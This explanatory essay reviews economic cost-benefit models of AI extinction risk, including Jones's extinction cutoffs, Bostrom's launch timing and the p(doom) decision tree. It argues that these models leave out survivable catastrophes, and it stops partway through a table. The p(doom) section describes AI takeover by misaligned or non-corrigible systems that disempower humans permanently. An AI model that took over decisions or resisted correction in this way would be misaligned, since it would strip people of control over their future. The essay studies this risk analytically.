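# Economic models of AI that allow only extinction or prosperity, and the outcomes they leave out

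## How do the models weigh growth against extinction?

Advanced artificial intelligence could speed up economic growth far beyond any rate on record, but many AI researchers think it could also cause human extinction. Economists have begun to use cost-benefit analysis to work out how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting in return for the growth. Most of their models are two-outcome models, in which developing AI leads either to human extinction or to prosperity shared by all.

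Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, built one of the clearest examples. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Jones (2023) asked under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Jones treats the gains and the danger as linked, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity, so society cannot choose the gains alone. His results show how the answer depends on the assumptions. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where he is a fellow, Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

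### The ingredients

Jones starts from expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Utility is a number that measures how good a person's life is in a given situation. To compare risky options, an economist multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so expected utility in a two-outcome model is the probability of survival times the utility of life in prosperity.

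An imagined social planner makes the choice on behalf of everyone. Everyone in the model consumes the same amount, so a single person, the representative agent, can stand for the whole population. The planner also discounts the future. At a discount rate ρ of 1% a year, utility a century from now counts for about 37% as much as the same utility today.

Utility depends on consumption, c, through a formula that economists use widely:

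u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is exactly 1, a case called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū. For example, if γ is 2 and consumption is measured in multiples of today's American average, utility in Jones's calibration is 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times, and it never reaches the ceiling of 7.

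The constant ū also settles how good it is to be alive at all, and Jones fixes it with evidence on what people pay to avoid dying. Economists observe the sums that people pay, or demand in wages, for small changes in their risk of death, and scale those sums up to a whole life. American government agencies use about $10 million or more per life, as Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes in a companion paper on safety spending. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States was around $40,000 in the 2023 calibration, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In symbols, the value of a year of life is

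v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c),

where u′(c) is the utility that one more dollar of consumption brings. Dividing by it turns utility into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption. Jones picks ū for each γ so that v equals 6 today, which gives 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simple model the planner decides only how many years, T, to run a powerful but dangerous AI. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs and ends at c₀·e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level. Each year of running also carries a risk δ of killing everyone, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones compresses time to keep the problem easy: all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount for ever after. Expected welfare for N people is

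e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT)).

The population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to T leaves −δ + g/v(c). The planner should therefore keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g but carries a probability δ of losing lives worth v years of consumption each. Jones sets v at 6 today for every γ. At 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the first year therefore brings a gain of 10% of consumption against an expected loss of 6%, so the planner runs the AI. At a 2% annual risk, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never switches the AI on. The break-even risk is one sixth of the growth rate for every γ, or about 1.7% a year at 10% growth.

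Risk aversion matters once the AI is running. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more and further gambling becomes less attractive, and γ determines how quickly that happens. With log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 requires multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% annual risk follow.

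| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's model, a planner with log utility runs the AI for forty years if the annual risk of extinction is 1%, accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If the annual risk is 2%, the same planner shuts the AI down at once. The decision therefore depends on a twofold difference in a risk that nobody can measure, and Jones describes both figures as "completely made up".

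The formula also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how long to run the AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes double the average values it at 13 years. Given 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the poorer person would run the AI for about eleven years and the richer one would refuse to start. Jones makes the same general point about poor countries and low-income Americans, though the planner in the model considers only average consumption.

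Jones's assumption that the economy does not grow at all without AI inflates the table's highest figure. Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* for readers outside economics, let ordinary growth of 2% a year continue after the AI stops and spread the risk over time. For near-log utility at 10% growth and 1% risk, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, because the planner gives up less by stopping.

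### Whether to build it at all

In Jones's second model, society chooses whether to adopt the AI permanently or never use it, rather than how long to use it. Adoption kills everyone at the start with probability δ, which is now a one-time risk instead of an annual one. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever, and people may also live longer. Without AI, growth continues at its ordinary 2% a year.

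Write U(AI) for total discounted welfare with AI, given survival, and U(no AI) for welfare without it. Adopting is better when (1 − δ)·U(AI) is larger than U(no AI). The two sides are equal at

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI).

The extinction cutoff, δ*, is the highest probability of extinction at which developing AI is still worthwhile in the model. Jones therefore does not have to guess the actual risk, and readers can compare their own estimates with δ*.

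Welfare here is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date. Births add people and deaths remove them, so the planner in effect discounts the future at a combined rate r: the discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones takes the first two together as 1% a year and the death rate as another 1%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years and makes r equal to 2%. For γ = 2, with today's consumption set at 1, welfare per person alive today works out to

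U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

The first term is welfare if utility were at its ceiling from the start. The second is the welfare lost because utility takes time to approach that ceiling. Without AI, g is 2% and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI-driven growth of 10%, the loss shrinks to 8.3 and welfare is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones calculated cutoffs for this case and three others. In one of them AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year, so that people live to 200 on average. The remaining two assume a singularity, here an immediate jump to infinite consumption, with and without the longer lives. These are the figures in the 2023 version:

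| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones revised this model before publication. Houlden describes a later version in which individuals discount their own future at one rate and the planner discounts the welfare of future generations at another. The cutoffs moved a little, but their pattern stayed the same. In Jones's slides for an NBER meeting in July 2025, which recap the published article, they are 33% for log utility, 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, and 25% for γ = 3 with mortality halved.

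### Why riches buy so little and longer life so much

The cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 are low because utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2, an average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite consumption could add only 1, while extinction would take away 6. Ordinary growth would also close part of the gap without AI. With 2% growth a year and the future discounted at r, people without AI get half of what an instant jump to the ceiling would give them. AI can add only the other half, and half of one seventh is 7.1%, the cutoff for infinite consumption in the table. Growth of 10% a year already captures two thirds of what AI can add, so a singularity adds little more.

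When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so a singularity that brings infinite consumption also brings infinite utility. It is then worth taking any risk of extinction below 100% to reach one. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

The ceiling does not limit the value of longer life, because that value does not depend on raising consumption. A lower death rate gives people more years at whatever level of utility they have reached, while extinction takes years of life away. Jones describes the two as being "in the same units". For an individual, death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad, so only the total risk matters. In the formula for γ = 2, halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5% and raises the first term from 350 to 467, which is much larger than any effect growth can have. If AI halved mortality and left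 growth at 2%, the cutoff would be about 26%, so faster growth contributes only three points of the 29% in the table.

The size of this effect depends on how the planner counts people. With a constant birth rate, fewer deaths also mean a permanently larger population, and the planner adds up the welfare of everyone who lives. Jones checked this with another example, in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed span. Doubling the span doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up utility without discounting would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double it. Someone who does not think a larger population is better in itself has less reason to accept these numbers, although people alive today would still value their own extra years.

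Giving future generations more weight can support either extreme caution or an extreme gamble, depending on whether AI also lowers mortality. Suppose the planner gives them much more weight, so that r falls to 0.55% without AI. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't change mortality, the cutoff for γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as r does, because the planner is risking an almost endless future for a limited gain. If AI also halves mortality, r falls to 0.05% in the world with AI. Welfare at the ceiling is then eleven times as large as it would be at the old death rate, and the cutoff rises above 90% even for γ = 3.

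### How firm are the inputs?

Whether the prospect of growth alone justifies a large risk depends more on risk aversion than on any other input. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found the same dependence in a model with a different structure, where the danger builds up gradually as AI-driven consumption grows. Very little risk was acceptable when risk aversion (γ) was above 1, however much growth accelerated, and much more was acceptable when it was 1 or below.

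Economists disagree on the right value of γ. Jones points to a large macroeconomics literature that uses values above 1. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Jones's discussant at a 2025 NBER meeting, challenged this in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). Lashkari noted that, in this framework, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of life by (γ + 1/v)%. Studies put that increase between 0.5% and 1%. If v is 6, γ must therefore lie between about 0.3 and 0.8, a range in which utility has no ceiling and the cutoffs are very high.

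The objection is serious, because Jones relies on the same kind of evidence to set v at 6, but it is not decisive. The studies compare people at incomes that exist today, while the models apply the curve to consumption fifty times higher, or infinite. An error in the curve's shape that is too small to notice at observed incomes can determine whether there is a ceiling. The ceiling may also rise over time. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that new medicines and other products might let a rich person live better in the future than any amount of money allows now, which would amount to an increase in ū.

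Another question is whose risk aversion counts. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, they may take risks that most of those affected would refuse.

Jones chose a growth rate of 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks which still need humans will delay the large gains until AI can do nearly all of them. The danger could come sooner, since damaging one part of a system can be enough to make the whole system fail. For example, someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If the risk were delayed less than the benefits, the cutoffs would be lower.

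Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. He notes that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and then apply calculations like his to the remaining risk. His 2025 companion paper is about how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Jones calls the danger in his models existential risk, a term that has a wider meaning in the philosophical work he cites. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later paper *Existential Risk* keeps both parts and specifies that the lost potential is for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord also uses the term broadly in *The Precipice* (2020), where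 an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

People can survive an existential catastrophe under this definition. Bostrom sorted such disasters into four classes, and only the one he called "bangs" consists of sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value. Bostrom requires permanence in every class. He does not count a brutal worldwide regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

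In his introduction, Jones describes AI researchers' warnings that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but his model includes only annihilation. With probability δ every human dies, and otherwise everyone enjoys the faster growth. In his discussion, Lashkari asked about the omitted outcomes, which he classed as existential catastrophes that do not end in death. His examples were mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment that people find in work.

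Jones calls δ* an existential risk cutoff, so readers may compare it with published estimates of existential risk, but those estimates can define the term differently. An estimate that follows Bostrom's definition may include futures in which billions of people live on with no say over what happens to them. Comparing that estimate with δ* means assigning those people a utility of zero, as if they were dead. If an estimate covers only extinction, the comparison counts the same people as sharing in the prosperity.

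## Which models have only two outcomes, and why?

Economists and philosophers who weigh AI's benefits against its dangers often describe many kinds of future but give most of them the same value in their equations. The number of outcomes in a model therefore depends on how many different levels of welfare it contains.

### A tree with five endings

Growiec and Prettner organise *The Economics of p(doom)*, which Growiec lists as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, around a decision tree. "P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The tree has four forks:

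- Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within some chosen period with probability p1.
- If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p2, and humans can no longer interfere.
- If it takes over, its goals are misaligned, or incompatible with long-run human flourishing, with probability p3.
- If its goals are good at first, it is still non-corrigible with probability p4. A non-corrigible AI does not correct its goals when they turn out to be flawed or when circumstances change.

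These four forks lead to five endings. The third column of the table gives the probability of each ending for someone who has no idea which way any fork will go and so sets each at 50%.

| Path | Probability | All four at 50% | Ending | Welfare in the calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p1 | 50% | More of the same | Ordinary growth |
| AI arrives but does not take over | p1(1 − p2) | 25% | Somewhat faster growth | Ordinary growth |
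| Takeover by misaligned AI | p1p2p3 | 12.5% | Doom | Zero |
| Takeover by aligned but non-corrigible AI | p1p2(1 − p3)p4 | 6.25% | Abundance, then doom | Abundance until doom, then zero |
| Takeover by aligned, corrigible AI | p1p2(1 − p3)(1 − p4) | 6.25% | Lasting abundance | Abundance |

Two of the paths end in doom, so

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4,

which is about 19% in this example. Trees with similar totals can describe very different futures. In another of the paper's illustrations, AI is certain to arrive, takeover has a probability of 80%, and misalignment and non-corrigibility have 10% each. P(doom) is then 15%, but the chance of lasting abundance is 65% instead of 6%. P(doom) also combines the danger of a takeover with the chance that one happens at all. Once AI has taken over, the risk of doom is 75% in the first example and 19% in the second.

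Growiec and Prettner use "AI doom" to mean "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". Under permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose for good the ability to shape their collective future. The welfare calculation does not distinguish the two. For an immediate risk of misalignment, it compares welfare without a takeover, W₀, with

W = p3 · 0 + (1 − p3) · W_A,

where W_A is welfare in lasting abundance. The two are equal when p3 is 1 − W₀/W_A, which has the same form as Jones's extinction cutoff. The zero is the value of extinction, so people who live on without power count as dead.

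Several of the failures that Growiec and Prettner describe would leave survivors. In one, the AI stops working. People cannot operate the machines it has built, so they have to rebuild with their own labour and may fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict. In another, the side effects of rapid growth build up until they threaten people's minds as well as their bodies, as people lose agency and purpose or suffer in a dystopia. The equations have no separate welfare level for any of these outcomes.

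They do include one intermediate case, in which AI brings abundance for T years and then extinction. Discounting can make this a fairly mild catastrophe. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first fifty years account for 78% of the value of a constant, perpetual stream of utility, so extinction in year fifty loses only 22%. At that rate, with γ at 1.5 and growth of 30%, the highest probability of extinction the planner tolerates is more than four times as high when extinction comes after fifty years as when it is immediate. The method can therefore handle outcomes between prosperity and extinction once someone gives them a value.

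Growiec and Prettner conclude that even an AI that is aligned in principle could plausibly leave many people badly off, because it needs a rule for combining the welfare of different people, and people disagree about which rule is right. They consider three. An AI that maximises total utility might create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximises average utility would have reason to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. One that maximises the utility of the worst-off person would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. Growiec and Prettner then leave inequality out of their calculations.

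The tree also assigns no existential risk to the branch where AI arrives but does not take over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total danger. A dictator who ruled permanently with the help of obedient AI would belong on this branch, and the calculation would treat the dictator's subjects as if they had the welfare that comes with ordinary growth.

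### Measuring the gains in years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the gains from AI in years of life instead of consumption. He counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The average person has roughly 40 years left, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, so people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

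Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom extends the formula to the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are positive weights for the quality of life, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

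This is Jones's cutoff again, with quality-weighted years in place of utility. The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumed length of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting at 3% a year would lower it from 97% to 44%, because the expected future would be worth 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it.

Bostrom's next model lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formula without discounting gives an optimal wait of about nine years, which leaves a 32% risk at launch. Later versions add discounting, a better quality of life, diminishing value for extra years, and safety tests. In all of them, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a much longer life. This range of outcomes is much narrower than Bostrom's own 2002 definition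 of existential risk, which includes disasters that people survive.

### Who gets the longer life?

The section on distribution in Bostrom's paper is mainly about how the best launch date differs between people. Old and sick people have less time to wait and poor people have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off would launch earlier. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in the launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves this outside the paper's scope. His argument for speed on behalf of the poor assumes that they would receive the benefits. If they would not, giving them priority could be a reason to wait.

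Bostrom lists coups, concentrated power and totalitarian control among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire, but none of his models includes them as possible results of launching superintelligence.

Bostrom also suggests that, under his assumptions, the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%, rather than 97%, because misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. This depends heavily on how well the survivors live. If AI is certain to be misaligned, and each survivor gains 1,400 years of good life, launching raises average life expectancy as long as more than 3% of people survive. But if survivors have only their ordinary 40 years, launching cannot raise it even if nobody dies. His models do not specify what life under misaligned AI would be like.

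In the same discussion, he suggests that the risk can be read more generally as the expected fraction of people who die. A reader objected online that the first model then treats two very different gambles as equal: a 97% chance that everyone dies, and the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader expected most people to find the second gamble horrible, but argued that it is better because the survivors could have descendants.

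Bostrom replied that the first model was meant to show only when launching would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. His later models allow for the diminishing value of extra years but still give every survivor the same gains. Other readers questioned the assumption of equal gains. One argued that powerful people might align AI with themselves and dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death for many. Another doubted that everyone would get the longer life.

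In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom raised objections that adding more outcomes would not resolve. Bostrom's analysis considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being instead of their preferences. If someone would rather see humanity continue than live to 1,000, that preference does not affect the result. Haggstrom also criticised Bostrom's paper for ignoring consent and argued that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

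### When stopping is also dangerous

In the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, a world without advanced AI is free of existential risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, instead studied how technology in general affects the chance that civilisation survives. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's original version of the model, the hazard rate, or the risk of catastrophe at each moment, is

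m = m̄ · C^ε · H^(−β),

where C is consumption, H is the production of safety, and m̄, ε and β are constants. If consumption and safety both double, the hazard is 2^(ε−β) times as high as before. When ε is larger than β, safety must therefore grow faster than consumption just to keep the risk from rising. A later version replaces H with the share of output that society gives up to reduce the risk.

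Aschenbrenner and Trammell give two reasons why faster growth might lower the total risk. The first is that civilisation spends less time at each level of technology. For example, if one stage carries a risk of 1% a year, spending a century there brings a 63% chance of catastrophe, while passing through in fifty years brings 39%. The second is that richer people, as in Jones's models, value survival more and extra consumption less, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Under the best policy, the risk first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". (Economists use the name Kuznets curve for problems, such as pollution, that may worsen and then improve as countries get richer.)

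In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises the risk is typically above zero. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety.

This conclusion depends on someone responding to the danger. Growiec and Prettner use a similar hazard for an AI that has fixed its goals and takes no precautions. In one version, the hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption. If ε is 0.001, consumption starts at 1 and the economy grows by 30% a year, the risk rises by 0.03 percentage points each year. Extinction is then eventually certain, and humanity survives 72 years on average. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of Aschenbrenner's original model on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the hazard equation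 "a vast simplification" and finds that its conclusions are not very robust.

The risk of catastrophe changes over time in these models, but there is only one kind of catastrophe. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) defined an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. The model therefore has no outcome in which people survive a disaster with, for example, half the welfare they would have had in shared prosperity.

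### A disaster that people survive

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a different kind of danger in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, humanity survives and the economy keeps running, but some of the industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back, in which case the damage continues.

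The best policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is usually to adopt the technology gradually, so that society can learn about the danger before too many industries depend on it. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In Jones's adoption model, by contrast, faster growth always makes AI more attractive, because extinction destroys the same lives however productive the AI is.

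In his companion paper on safety spending, Jones found that at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he considered, even without counting future generations. The table compares that model with the others.

| Model | Possible outcomes | Welfare in the bad outcome | Danger without advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, whether and how long to use AI | Extinction or shared growth | Zero | None |
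| Jones, safety spending | Extinction or survival | Zero | Not part of the choice |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Doom (immediate or delayed) or shared abundance | Zero once doom arrives | None |
| Bostrom | Everyone dies or everyone lives much longer | Zero further years of life | Ordinary deaths |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Existential catastrophe or continued growth | About zero | Risk from existing technology |
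| Acemoglu and Lensman | Lasting damage or faster growth | Depends on the damage | None from the old technology |

### Why modellers keep to two outcomes

A model with only two outcomes can produce a single cutoff, such as Jones's δ*. Adding a third outcome requires estimating its probability and judging how good or bad it would be, and the cutoff for extinction then depends on both.

A simple model can also isolate one trade-off. Bostrom argues that a complete analysis may be impossible, and that including every consideration from the start would obscure simpler points. Jones's model, for example, has only growth and extinction, so it is easy to see that the ceiling on utility matters more than the speed of growth. Including half a dozen outcomes would make this much harder to see.

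There is also very little data. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) has no historical precedent or close analogy, and they know of no expert estimates for the four probabilities in their tree, so they had to use their own rough guesses. But a lack of data is a weak reason to leave an outcome out. Leaving it out gives it a probability of zero, which is also a guess, and the probability of human extinction by AI can't be estimated from historical data either.

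Publishing habits may also contribute. In an online comment, Growiec wrote that the long-standing assumptions of macroeconomics are very hard to challenge because reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and journal editors prefer to avoid risk.

Growiec and Prettner also argue that some of their omissions make their results conservative, because they already recommend great caution and including misuse or a dislike of inequality would strengthen the case for it. This is reasonable for those two omissions, but they also count disempowered people as dead, which overstates the harm if such people would still have lives worth living. Bostrom's omissions are harder to defend as conservative, because an early launch is often best in his models. If most people could survive a launch but end up under permanent oppression, the case for launching early would be weaker than he calculates.

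## What does a third outcome do to the acceptable risk?

Adding a third outcome to a two-outcome model takes two more numbers, the outcome's probability and its relative welfare. Suppose AI leads to extinction with probability δ, to the third outcome with probability q, and to shared prosperity otherwise. The third outcome could be a lasting dictatorship, a permanent loss of control or anything else that people survive. Its relative welfare, w, is its welfare divided by welfare in shared prosperity. The outcome is as good as prosperity if w is 1, as bad as extinction if w is 0, and worse if w is negative.

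With W_A for welfare in shared prosperity and W₀ for welfare without AI, expected welfare from developing AI is

(1 − δ − q) · W_A + q · w · W_A + δ · 0.

Developing AI is worthwhile if this is larger than W₀. Dividing both sides by W_A leaves W₀/W_A on the right, which equals 1 − δ*, where δ* is the extinction cutoff from the two-outcome model. The condition simplifies to

δ + q(1 − w) < δ*.

The third outcome therefore counts as an extra extinction risk of q(1 − w), its extinction-equivalent probability. For example, a 10% chance of a future worth 70% of shared prosperity does the same expected harm as a 3% chance of extinction.

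Since W₀/W_A is 1 − δ*, the cutoff also shows which outcomes are worse than never building AI. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, so life without AI is worth about 95% of shared prosperity. A future worth 90% of shared prosperity is therefore worse than ordinary growth in this model. With near-log utility, the cutoff is 35% and life without AI is worth only 65% of shared prosperity, so the same future would be a large improvement.

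### Two directions of error

Leaving out the third outcome can make the model either too tolerant of extinction or too cautious, depending on whether the modeller has counted that outcome's probability as part of prosperity or of extinction.

Counting a third outcome as prosperity when it is worth less makes the acceptable risk of extinction too high. For example, if the cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9% and there is a 5% chance of an outcome worth half as much as shared prosperity, that outcome uses up 2.5 percentage points of the cutoff. The highest acceptable risk of extinction then falls to 2.4%. If the outcome's probability is 9.8%, it uses up the whole cutoff, and AI is not worth developing even with no risk of extinction.

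If the modeller has counted the third outcome as extinction, the model is too cautious. Let D be the total probability of "doom", and suppose people survive in a share s of those cases, with relative welfare w. Doom is then equivalent to an extinction risk of D(1 − s·w), so the highest acceptable D is δ*/(1 − s·w), where δ* is the highest acceptable extinction risk. If people survive in half of all doom cases at a relative welfare of 0.8, the highest acceptable D rises from 4.9% to 4.9%/0.6, or 8.2%.

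These results are new calculations from Jones's cutoffs, and he did not publish any of them. The table repeats the calculations for the two larger cutoffs.

| Cutoff with two outcomes (δ*) | Acceptable extinction risk if prosperity hides a 5% chance of w = 0.5 | Chance of w = 0.5 that uses up the whole cutoff | Acceptable total doom if half of it is survivable at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (γ = 2) | 2.4% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
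| 29% (γ = 2, mortality halved) | 26.5% | 58% | 48% |
| 35% (near-log utility) | 32.5% | 70% | 58% |

Counting a worse outcome as prosperity matters least where the acceptable risk is already large. The same 2.5 percentage points are half of the smallest cutoff but only 7% of the largest. Where the cutoff is tiny, almost any omitted outcome can change the decision. In one of Growiec and Prettner's central cases, with γ at 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner tolerates a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. A half-as-good outcome with a probability of 0.56% would reduce that tolerance to zero.

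This pattern does not hold for other outcomes that have been counted as doom. Correcting for those raises every cutoff by two thirds, so larger cutoffs rise by more percentage points.

A model can make both mistakes at once, and they may cancel. Suppose total doom is 4.9%, but half of that is a survivable outcome worth 0.8 as much as prosperity. The extinction-equivalent risk is then 2.9%, which is 2 points lower. A chance of just under 4% that apparent prosperity is really a future half as good would add those 2 points back.

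Published estimates often combine outcomes in this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe that includes outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The paper puts typical median forecasts of extinction at around 5%. If the other ten percentage points are all survivable, the extinction-equivalent total is 5% + 10% · (1 − w). This total lies between 5% and 15% for any w from 0 to 1, so w doesn't change the decision if the cutoff is 4.9% or 29%. But with Jones's cutoff of 7.1%, for infinite consumption and γ = 2, AI is worth developing only if w is above 0.79.

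People may disagree widely about that number. *Levels of Doom*, an online post that separates disempowerment from both extinction and a very good future, argues that some people won't find disempowerment undesirable, or will think it unavoidable even if things go well. So two people could accept the same forecasts and cutoff but reach opposite decisions.

### When two outcomes are enough

A two-outcome model gives the right answer if its user treats δ as the extinction-equivalent total instead of the literal probability of extinction. The model does not have to change, but the user needs at least a rough value for w. Bostrom's suggestion that P(doom) could mean the expected fraction of people who die is a special case, where w is the share of people who survive, provided that every survivor gets the full benefits.

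Another way to keep two outcomes is to leave δ unchanged and lower the value of survival. Suppose 5% of the futures in which people survive are only half as good as shared prosperity. Average welfare among survivors is 2.5% lower than in the original model. In Jones's example with γ = 2, it falls from 341.7 to 333.1, and the cutoff falls to 2.4%.

Choosing between policies also requires that they raise or lower the probabilities of all the bad outcomes together. A research programme that halves each probability halves the extinction-equivalent total. Someone who counts disempowered people as dead will overstate the total but still rank such policies correctly.

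The budget may be wrong even if the ranking is right. In his companion paper on safety spending, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% risk of a future worth half as much as survival is worth about $50,000. If half of the risk is of this second kind, treating all of it as a risk of death overstates the justified spending by a third.

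### Policies that trade one danger for another

A single number isn't enough to judge a policy that reduces one danger and increases another. For example, if governments merged all advanced AI development into one closely guarded project, the risk of extinction might fall by 2 percentage points, because nobody would have to race, while the risk of a permanent dictatorship rose by 5 points. The merger would be an improvement only if 2 is larger than 5(1 − w), so w must be above 0.6.

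The right decision on the merger depends on how bad the dictatorship would be. Someone who looks only at extinction ignores this and will always approve the merger. So does someone who adds the probabilities of extinction and dictatorship together as "doom", but they will always reject it, because the sum rises by 3 points.

### Relative welfare is not a fixed number

Modellers usually report results for several values of risk aversion and several discount rates. They cannot use one value of w throughout, because w depends on both.

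Take a future in which everyone survives but consumption stays at today's level forever. The next table applies Jones's formulas, with his 10% growth under AI, 2% growth without it and unchanged mortality. (The cutoff in the first row is slightly above Jones's 35% because he used γ = 1.01.)

| Risk aversion (γ) | Cutoff (δ*) | Relative welfare of stagnation (w) | A 10% chance of stagnation counts as an extinction risk of | Highest acceptable chance of stagnation if nobody risks extinction |
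|---|---|---|---|---|
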